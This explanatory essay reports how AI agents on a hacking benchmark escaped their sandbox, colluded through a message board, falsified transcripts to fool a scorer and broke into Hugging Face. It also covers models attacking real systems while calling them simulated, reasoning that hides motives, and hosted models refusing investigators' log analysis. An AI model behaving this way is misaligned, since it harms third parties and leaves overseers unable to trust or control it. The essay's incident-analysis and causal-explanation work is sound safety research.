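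### Reconstructing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a different incident from the one at AISI in the same month. In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

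| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that it can continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
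| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is safe. |
| 19 July | An alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The 19 July alert came eleven and a half days after agents got online, and it was about something else. Comparing records revealed OpenAI's connection to the attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them.

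OpenAI could have found these runs earlier. The responders in June saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board, and an internal team had noticed similar activity in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board and its significance in early July. Better logs alone would not have fixed this. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

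Hugging Face had to establish what happened without access to OpenAI's records. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The count includes only the actions they could recover. According to a summary reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had been using and matched them to Hugging Face's own logs. Hugging Face also published an animated "replay", which plays back the company's stored events without re-executing anything.

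Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first blocked its requests, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator who submits attack commands from an attacker. The company then switched to an open model on its own computers. An operator that plans to investigate with AI should test beforehand whether the model will process logs that contain attack commands.

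### From one agent to 700

The first public account, on 16 July, described an "autonomous AI agent system" working through many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. In its longer account on 27 July, Hugging Face still referred to "the agent" and inferred that the agent's goal was to steal the test's solutions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a very different account a month later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

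Hugging Face had mostly seen commands, many of them through the same outside machine, so it understandably described a single attacker. METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so it could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it.

METR's account also changed as it received more records. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the break-in. The investigators saw the word "PHASEONE" in them and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, selected by a search for the message board, they learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Investigators who receive only the obviously bad runs can miss the run that organised them.

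To estimate how much was still missing from the broader set, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that produced them. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Resets of the agents' computers had erased parts of most transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

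A harder problem was that agents had falsified some of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had arranged for a tool call to run a different command from the one displayed. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments whose preparations were visible in the transcripts, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. A chain of hashes would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the software wrote them. A separate log on the machine that executes the commands might have helped, provided that the agents couldn't reach it.

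Hashes could also have shown whether agents altered old messages on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. METR thinks such changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outsider on 13 July, investigators could have checked the messages posted by then.

Neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the research model or repeat its runs, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it left the investigators with only stored outputs. An operator in this position could keep one isolated copy of the model for investigators.

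There was so much material that METR had to rely on AI as well. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and spent about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. These AI assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. METR saw no sign that they lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a group of outsiders found a trail of links that the agents had left on a public website, and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code from it. Hugging Face had not known about the links, although this detailed record of the attack had been publicly available for over two months. It told the group that the contents duplicated material it already had, which is some reassurance that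 its reconstruction hadn't missed much.

### Searching for runs that nobody has reported

An operator that learns of one bad run needs to know whether there are others. This is difficult even for a company that keeps its transcripts, as Anthropic found when its search for its own incidents missed one at first.

To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent do the searching for the first scan of about 141,000 transcripts. Staff came across the missing set only in August, while collecting material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

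In all four incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A search for runs with permission to go online would therefore have missed these incidents. Operators need to log what an agent can reach as well as what they meant to allow.

The second search also covered training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first pass checked for signs such as public web addresses and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review.

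Reading all 481 million closely would have taken far more work, but each stage of a search like this can miss cases. The first pass can't find a harmful run that left none of the signs it looks for. The second pass needs a very accurate reader. If Claude had wrongly flagged even one transcript in 1,000, staff would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find the seven runs involved in the four incidents.

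The reader can also trust the model's account too much. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that examine models' reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because Mythos 5 had claimed so often to be in a simulation that they accepted the claim. A search that also used network logs would depend less on the model's account, since those logs record which outside systems a run contacted, whatever the model wrote about them.

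## Explaining why a run went as it did

A complete record shows what an agent did at each step, and a good replay repeats those steps. Neither explains why the agent took them, and it isn't clear that any method can do so for an agent whose runs differ.

Suppose that, before the shop added the identity check to its refund tool, a customer told the refund agent that a colleague had already done the check, and the agent paid without one. An investigator restarts the model many times from the point just after that message. The agent runs the check in 90% of the restarts, passes the case to staff in 7% and pays in 3%. The model reads the same text every time, so the text can't explain why the original run ended in a refund when most restarts ended in a check.

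### Explaining an unlikely event

Philosophers debated this problem long before agents existed, mostly with examples from physics and medicine. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument that gives good reason to expect the event. If the relevant laws are only statistical, the facts must still make the event highly probable. The agent had only a 3% chance of paying, so by this standard nothing explains why it did.

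The requirement has awkward results. Paresis, a late stage of syphilis, develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. By Hempel's standard, a doctor can't explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis. A high probability isn't enough to explain an outcome either. People with a cold who take vitamin C will very probably recover within two weeks, but the vitamin doesn't explain their recovery, because recovery is also very probable without it.

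Wesley Salmon concluded in *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971) that a factor explains an event if it changes the event's probability, whether or not the resulting probability is high. Suppose the agent pays the refund without checking in only 0.1% of restarts when the investigator deletes the sentence about the colleague. The sentence made an unchecked refund 30 times as likely, so it belongs in the explanation even though a refund was still unlikely.

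Peter Railton wanted the explanation to include a mechanism as well. In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), the main example is a uranium nucleus that decays in a particular short period. A physicist derives the tiny chance of decay from a theory of the nucleus, then adds that the decay occurred. If the process is random, the physicist has left nothing out. For an LLM, the investigator can measure the 3% but can't yet derive it from the model's weights in a way a person could follow.

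These accounts explain why the agent paid the refund, but a complaint usually asks why it paid rather than running the identity check. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis held that this question has no answer when the outcome is a matter of chance. On his view, we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. To explain why one event happened rather than another, we cite a part of that history that would have been missing if the other had happened. The refund and the identity check have the same history up to the random draw, so no such part exists.

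Christopher Hitchcock replied in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) that someone who asks "why A rather than B?" takes for granted that one of the two happened. Roughly, a factor helps to answer the question if it changes the probability of A given that either A or B happened. With the customer's sentence, refunds make up 3 of every 93 restarts that end in a refund or a check, or 3.2%. If the agent runs the check in 95% of restarts without the sentence, that share is 0.1 of every 95.1, or about 0.1%. The sentence therefore helps to explain why the agent paid rather than ran the check, even though most runs with the sentence ended in a check.

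Lewis and Hitchcock could agree on all these percentages and still disagree about whether a factor that shifts the odds without settling the outcome answers the question. Hitchcock's answer is useful to an engineer because it identifies something to fix. It is less useful to an honest customer who sent the same message as the fraudster and had to go through the check, because no factor separates the two cases.

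Software differs from uranium in that an operator that saved the seed and uses deterministic serving software can recover the draw. The investigator might find that the draw was 0.02 and the model paid on any draw below 0.03. This meets even Lewis's demand, since the draw would have been different if the agent had run the check. It also shows that nobody at the shop picked the outcome. But it won't help prevent the next unchecked refund, which will come from a different draw.

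### Testing whether something was a cause

The usual counterfactual test for a cause in a particular case is that C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. This "but-for" test works well unless there is a backup. Suppose two copies of the agent are about to refund the same £60 order. The first copy pays, and the second finds the order already refunded and stops. If the first copy had not paid, the second would have, so the test wrongly implies that the first copy did not cause the refund.

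Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, C is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

- C and E both happened.
- There is some set W of other facts such that, if C had been different and W had stayed as it actually was, E would not have happened.
- No smaller part of C meets the second condition on its own.

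In the example, W is the fact that the second copy didn't pay. If we hold that fixed and remove the first copy's payment, no money leaves the account, so the first copy's payment was a cause.

The third condition matters when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the customer's sentence and an out-of-date database note both state that the customer has passed a check, and either alone would have led the agent to pay. The agent still pays if only one is deleted, so an investigator who deletes them one at a time would conclude that neither contributed. Under Halpern's definition, the two together are the cause.

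For an agent whose runs differ, "would not have happened" becomes a matter of probability, but the investigator can still say something about a single run. Of every 1,000 restarts with the customer's sentence, 30 end in an unchecked refund. Of every 1,000 without it, one does. Even if that one refund would have happened either way, the other 29 needed the sentence. So in at least 29/30 of the runs that had the sentence and ended in an unchecked refund, or about 97%, the refund would not have happened without it. In general, if p is the rate with the factor and q the lower rate without it, the share is at least

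(p − q)/p

This lower bound, which Pearl helped to establish, depends on the two sets of restarts differing only in that factor.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic has published one of the most detailed attempts to explain individual agent runs. It covers the four incidents from the company's cybersecurity evaluations and analyzes three of them in full. In each incident, the model's task was to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag", from a fictional target.

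Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It had read that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to register the name and publish malicious code under it. It succeeded after more than 1,300 actions, many of them attempts to get an email address or a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and all of them were probably security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

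An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured. The model went looking for the machine, decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into neighbouring machines that it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Opus 4.7 couldn't find its flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

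Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) said that when Claude's search led it to real systems, "it treated them as part of the exercise," as quoted by Good Morning America. The company based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, after applying four methods to the transcripts, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

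### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's main method was to read the reasoning that the models write out before each action. Some passages in Mythos 5's reasoning are hard to reconcile with a sincere mistake. In one, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection seemed like the real internet. One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not acceptable, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

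To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that a system was real, the researchers showed each tool result to a separate copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the result as real for only three of its actions, or about 1%.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies for a verdict, whereas Mythos 5 could ignore the question. It took no position after 27% of its actions and called the results simulated after 72%, so even among the results it did classify, it called fewer than 2% real.

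The copies also lacked Mythos 5's prompt, which wrongly ruled out internet access and so made it reasonable to start out sceptical that the internet was real. But suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times more likely than the real internet, and each tool result was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would then even the odds. Mythos 5 took over 1,800 actions after getting online but never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

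The research model ran tests over roughly 50,000 tokens and still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. During these tests, it labelled 31% of its evidence as real, whereas a separate copy labelled 66% as real. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion in 75% of the replays, so the mistake was its usual response to the situation rather than a chance result.

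Anthropic's caution about this method is that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Mythos 5's written reasoning might be an honest report of a biased belief or a justification for something it had already decided, and the text would read the same in both cases.

### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator can also stop a transcript partway, insert a question and see how the model answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions could affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

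The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but the audience has no bearing on whether a system is real.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In only 7% did it stop or reduce what it was doing. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

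Opus 4.7, by contrast, agreed 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time it also said it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't.

Anthropic warns that changing the wording of a question can change the answer. A model may also concede a point just to agree with the questioner. The research model admitted at least some bias in 100% of its answers, but the question had already described how the model explained away the evidence. Opus 4.7's concession has the same weakness. Each answer comes from a continuation that was not part of the original run, so it shows what the model would have said at that point if asked, which may differ from what drove its next action.

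### Reading the activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of English. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's paragraphs indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning suggested this. In one case, the model wrote that the simulation must have a source of cryptocurrency for players, but the autoencoder described a real, funded wallet. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the positions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2%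 in similar text.

Anthropic calls these results weak and inconclusive, because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabrications and the lens works one word at a time. Some readings also have an innocent interpretation. For example, the autoencoder produced the phrase "building a justification for continuing" for answers in which the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may simply have described the text.

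A check on the research model was more informative. The researchers looked for signs of rationalisation in 210 answers where the model had said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. They found a stable signal in only 10 of these, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Because both tools read activations without changing them, even an accurate reading would not show whether the hidden doubt, or the hidden excuse, affected what the model did.

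### Restarting edited transcripts

The researchers tested for an effect by editing the transcripts and restarting the models from the point of the edit. This is the investigator's experiment on the refund agent.

The research model recognised a real company and stopped, which looked like the most reassuring event in the three incidents. When the researchers restarted it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

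On Hempel's account, nothing explains the stop. On Salmon's, recognising a real company explains it, since the chance of stopping was 5.5% with the real name and apparently zero without it. By the (p − q)/p bound, recognising the company was very probably also a but-for cause. But it was far from sufficient, and anyone who read only the original transcript would have wrongly concluded that this model stops when it recognises a real victim.

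Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

Other edits gave these results:

| Model and situation | Edit | Result |
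|---|---|---|
| Research model, on recognising the company | Thought inserted that the situation is real | Stops in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
| Research model, same point | Neutral thought inserted | Stops in 14% |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | Signs that the internet is real | Acts outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never uploads by the original route |
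| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Record of a long-established business | Accesses the system in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Banner stating that access is not permitted | Accesses the system in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Note from the operator prohibiting access | Never accesses the system |

The signs of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but its actions stayed roughly the same. When it was about to commit to the plan, the signs raised the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. In one rerun it observed that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway. Even after the unambiguous line, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

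In July, Anthropic had given a single explanation for all three incidents, that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The edits suggest a different cause for each. The research model's behaviour depended on whether it believed the target was real. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 mostly continued with its plan unless something directly contradicted it.

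Reruns with a reminder to stay within the task's scope show how strong this tendency was. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one further turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. The other two models showed the same pattern. A shop's identity rule, stated once at the start of a long chat, might lose its effect in the same way, although nobody has tested that here.

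Part of the cause was outside the models. When the researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the evaluation software blocked the command.

Restarts have limits too. Inserted text and simulated tool results never match the original environment perfectly, and inserting text can itself change the model's behaviour. The neutral thought gave the research model no relevant information, yet it raised the model's rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%. The researchers also restarted each run from the middle, after the model had started to misbehave, so some of the later misbehaviour may just continue the earlier pattern. Another language model graded most of the results,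 which makes comparisons between edits more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the restarts are better evidence for a claim about causes, because they are the only one of the four methods that changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. They also don't rely on the model to describe itself correctly.

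### Sixteen corrections and a warning

A second team used this method on Mythos 5 after UK AISI's July 2026 incident. AISI had at first left open how far the agent recognised that its targets were real people. It returned to the question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which summarises a technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues.

Järviniemi and colleagues started from a point just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the real software project. The evaluation software periodically shortened the conversation to a summary. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 statements or hints that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. With each version, they let the model continue in some runs, with a simulator providing the tool results, and in others asked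 it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions in place, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

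Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would cause real harm. Preparing an attack also counts as attacking here. The size of the gap between what the models did and what they said depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

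These experiments make it hard to blame the incident on a simple misunderstanding. The original summary had called real people "personas", which could have misled the model. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in every version, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The wording may still have contributed to the original run.

The investigators believe that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", which means reaching the conclusion that lets it finish the task. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 cited this file in 90% of its answers as a sign that the target was staged, but many human programmers keep one. Mythos 5 also occasionally cited an issue it had posted itself as evidence.

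All 15 arguments favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments are easier to notice when their conclusion is false. The list was also drawn from answers that mostly said "simulated", so it would contain mostly arguments for that conclusion anyway. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, even with all 16 corrections in its summary.

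Anthropic found that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, whereas AISI's 16 corrections did not stop the attack. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool result, while AISI's corrections were in a summary that the model had read up to 50 turns earlier. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their agreement on biased reasoning isn't entirely independent. METR has been examining both sets of transcripts separately.

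Neither team has explained why Mythos 5 is like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training data, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it identified no single root cause. Restarts can't settle the question because they change what the model reads but not its weights.

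### How far written reasoning reports the real cause

Reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that made a difference to the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that gave away the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

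Both models are old now, and multiple-choice questions are a hard test for faithfulness, because a model can use a hint without mentioning it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a task is so hard that the model has to work out intermediate steps in writing, it can't easily leave them out.

This fits the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5's reasoning is a good guide to how it tried to get an email address, since it needed to plan those steps. It didn't need to work out in writing whether the attack was acceptable, so its reasoning is a much less reliable guide to that. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

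Unfaithful reasoning can still affect what a model does. The research model's reading of the evidence was biased, yet inserting a thought that the situation was real made it stop every time, and inserting the opposite thought kept it from ever stopping. Mythos 5, by contrast, came to write far more often that its target might be real, but this hardly affected its actions. An investigator therefore has to test, for each model and situation, whether the stated reason affected the action. For example, if the refund agent writes "a colleague has confirmed the customer's identity" before it pays, deleting that line and restarting would show whether the refund depended on it.

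### Finding the decisive step

The investigators of these incidents chose by hand which steps to restart from. With thousands of failed runs, a company would want software to find the step that caused each failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called Who&When, which contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step where a correction would have turned failure into success.

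Models then had to find that step by reading the record. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, asked models to locate and classify all the errors in 148 recorded runs, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Later methods rely more on counterfactuals. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) has a model suggest a correction for a step and predict how the run would then have gone. On the automatically generated systems in Who&When, this method found the right step 47.5% of the time, up from 16.7%. It only predicts the corrected run, whereas AgenTracer (2025) replays runs with corrected steps to label its training data. AgenTracer also inserts errors into successful runs, so that the right answer is known in advance. A small model trained on this data did better on Who&When than much larger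 general models.

These are results from 2025 models, and current ones may well score higher. But a single right answer is a doubtful target when runs differ, because a corrected step might lead to success in only 70% of reruns. An alternative is to restart from every step. Let Vₜ be the chance that the run ends in an unchecked refund, given everything up to step t. Each step's contribution is then Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. For the refund agent, invented figures might look like this:

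| Run so far | Chance of an unchecked refund | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the order | 0.1% | – |
| Customer says a colleague has done the check | 3% | 2.9 points |
| Agent writes that a colleague has confirmed the customer's identity | 60% | 57 points |
| Agent issues the refund | 100% | 40 points |

By this measure, the agent's own note is the decisive step, and the customer's sentence contributed very little because it rarely led to a refund. Yet at least 97% of such refunds would not have happened without that sentence. Two careful annotators could therefore mark different steps, and an engineer might want to fix both.

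A hundred restarts from each of 20 steps would take 2,000 runs, or £200 at 10p each. Restarting a run like Mythos 5's would cost far more, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's researchers followed their restarts for at most about ten actions, so they would have missed any effect that took longer to appear.

### What the shop can tell the customer

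The shop could defend this explanation of the unchecked refund. When restarted after the customer's message, this version of the model paid without a check in 3% of runs, compared with 0.1% when the sentence about a colleague was missing. The refund would very probably not have happened without that sentence, and it became likely when the agent wrote that a colleague had confirmed the customer's identity. Most runs with the same message end in a proper check, and this one differed because of a random draw.

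The account doesn't cover whether the agent believed the customer. Anthropic's July explanation failed on this kind of claim, and the shop can repair the agent without it. But the shop needs the exact model that the agent ran on, because a restart on a newer version would measure the newer version's chances. If the provider has retired the old model, the shop can still report what the agent did and wrote, but it can't show that the sentence made any difference.

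## Legal proof: evidence about a rate and evidence about one event

If the customer sues the shop for the missing £60, a judge has to decide what happened in one run. The shop might offer a certified failure rate, a log of the run, and an expert who has restarted the model hundreds of times. Courts treat these kinds of evidence differently, even when each makes a claim equally probable.

### Standards of proof

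In most civil cases, claimants must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this a preponderance of the evidence. US courts demand "clear and convincing evidence" in some civil cases with more at stake, such as when a state wants to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges usually tell juries that they must be sure of it.

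It is tempting to read these standards as probability thresholds. The civil threshold would then be 50%, so a customer whose story is 51% likely gets the whole £60 and one whose story is 49% likely gets nothing. The criminal threshold would depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) and acquitting has an expected cost of p. Convicting is the better choice only if

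10(1 − p) < p

so p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. American federal judges gave similar answers in a survey that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. On average they put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%, and clear and convincing evidence at about 75%.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that courts don't decide cases by checking whether a probability passes a threshold. Suppose the customer must prove both that the agent paid a stranger and that the shop was careless, and each is 70% likely. If the two are independent, there is a 49% chance that both are true. But courts generally ask whether the claimant has proved each part, so the customer wins. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the parts of a case are rarely independent, or that courts ought to multiply the probabilities. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo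 think that judges and juries mostly ask which side's story explains the evidence better.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

In Cohen's best-known objection, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely not to have paid. If that were enough to establish liability, the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Few people would hold any one spectator liable on this evidence. A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem. If only 10 people had paid, each spectator would be 99% likely not to have paid, and most of us would still not want to convict one picked at random.

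In another standard example, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. The driver can't identify it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1945. Rapid Transit was the only company with a licence to run a bus route on the street, but the court held that this did not prove the bus belonged to the company, since a private or chartered bus could also have used the street.

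Now suppose that half the buses are blue, and that a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that it was blue is again 80%, but this time a verdict against the company seems reasonable. In experiments by the psychologist Gary Wells in 1992, people gave similar probabilities in the two kinds of case but were much less willing to hold the company liable on traffic figures alone.

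Perhaps they were wrong. If 100 drivers have accidents like this one, a court that always refuses to act on the traffic figures will leave about 80 victims of Blue Bus without compensation, while a court that always finds against Blue Bus will make only about 20 mistakes. Anyone who prefers the first court has to justify the extra mistakes.

### What bare statistics lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the evidence must have an appropriate causal connection to the event. The witness says "blue" because a blue bus hit the car. The company's share of the traffic would have been 80% whether or not one of its buses was involved. The causal connection can also run from the evidence to the event, as when a motive helps to cause a crime.

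It is unclear which causal connections count as "appropriate". Blue Bus chose to run most of the buses on that road, which made it more likely that one of its buses would be there that night, so its market share has some causal connection to the accident. A court also can't observe the connection between a witness's words and the event. It can only judge how likely the connection is, which seems to bring back the probabilities Thomson wanted to avoid.

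David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if the court would probably not have had it, or would not have believed the claim, had the claim been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the traffic figures would have been the same. The rodeo example works the same way, but this is clearer if only 10 people paid. With Cohen's numbers, one more payment, by the defendant, would bring the chance that he didn't pay down to exactly 50%.

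Enoch and colleagues base their argument on incentives. A spectator who will lose in court whether or not they pay has no legal reason to pay. A small competitor of Blue Bus would never lose a case about an unidentified bus, so it would have less reason to drive carefully. Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should accept more mistakes just to have sensitive evidence.

This test has counterexamples too. Suppose a camera films a man stealing a car. If he hadn't done it, his identical twin would have, and the footage would have looked the same. The footage therefore isn't sensitive to which twin did it, but the man on film is still the thief. The incentive argument can also favour statistics. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from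 manufacturers in proportion to market share, partly because this would encourage companies to make safer drugs.

Neither account covers every case, but both identify something that a company's general record lacks when the dispute is about one payment.

### The disputed refund

Suppose the shop argues that its agent skips the identity check in only 1 run in 10,000, so it is 99.99% likely that the agent checked this customer's identity. The certificate has the same weakness as the traffic figures, because it was written before the run and would be the same whether or not the agent did the check.

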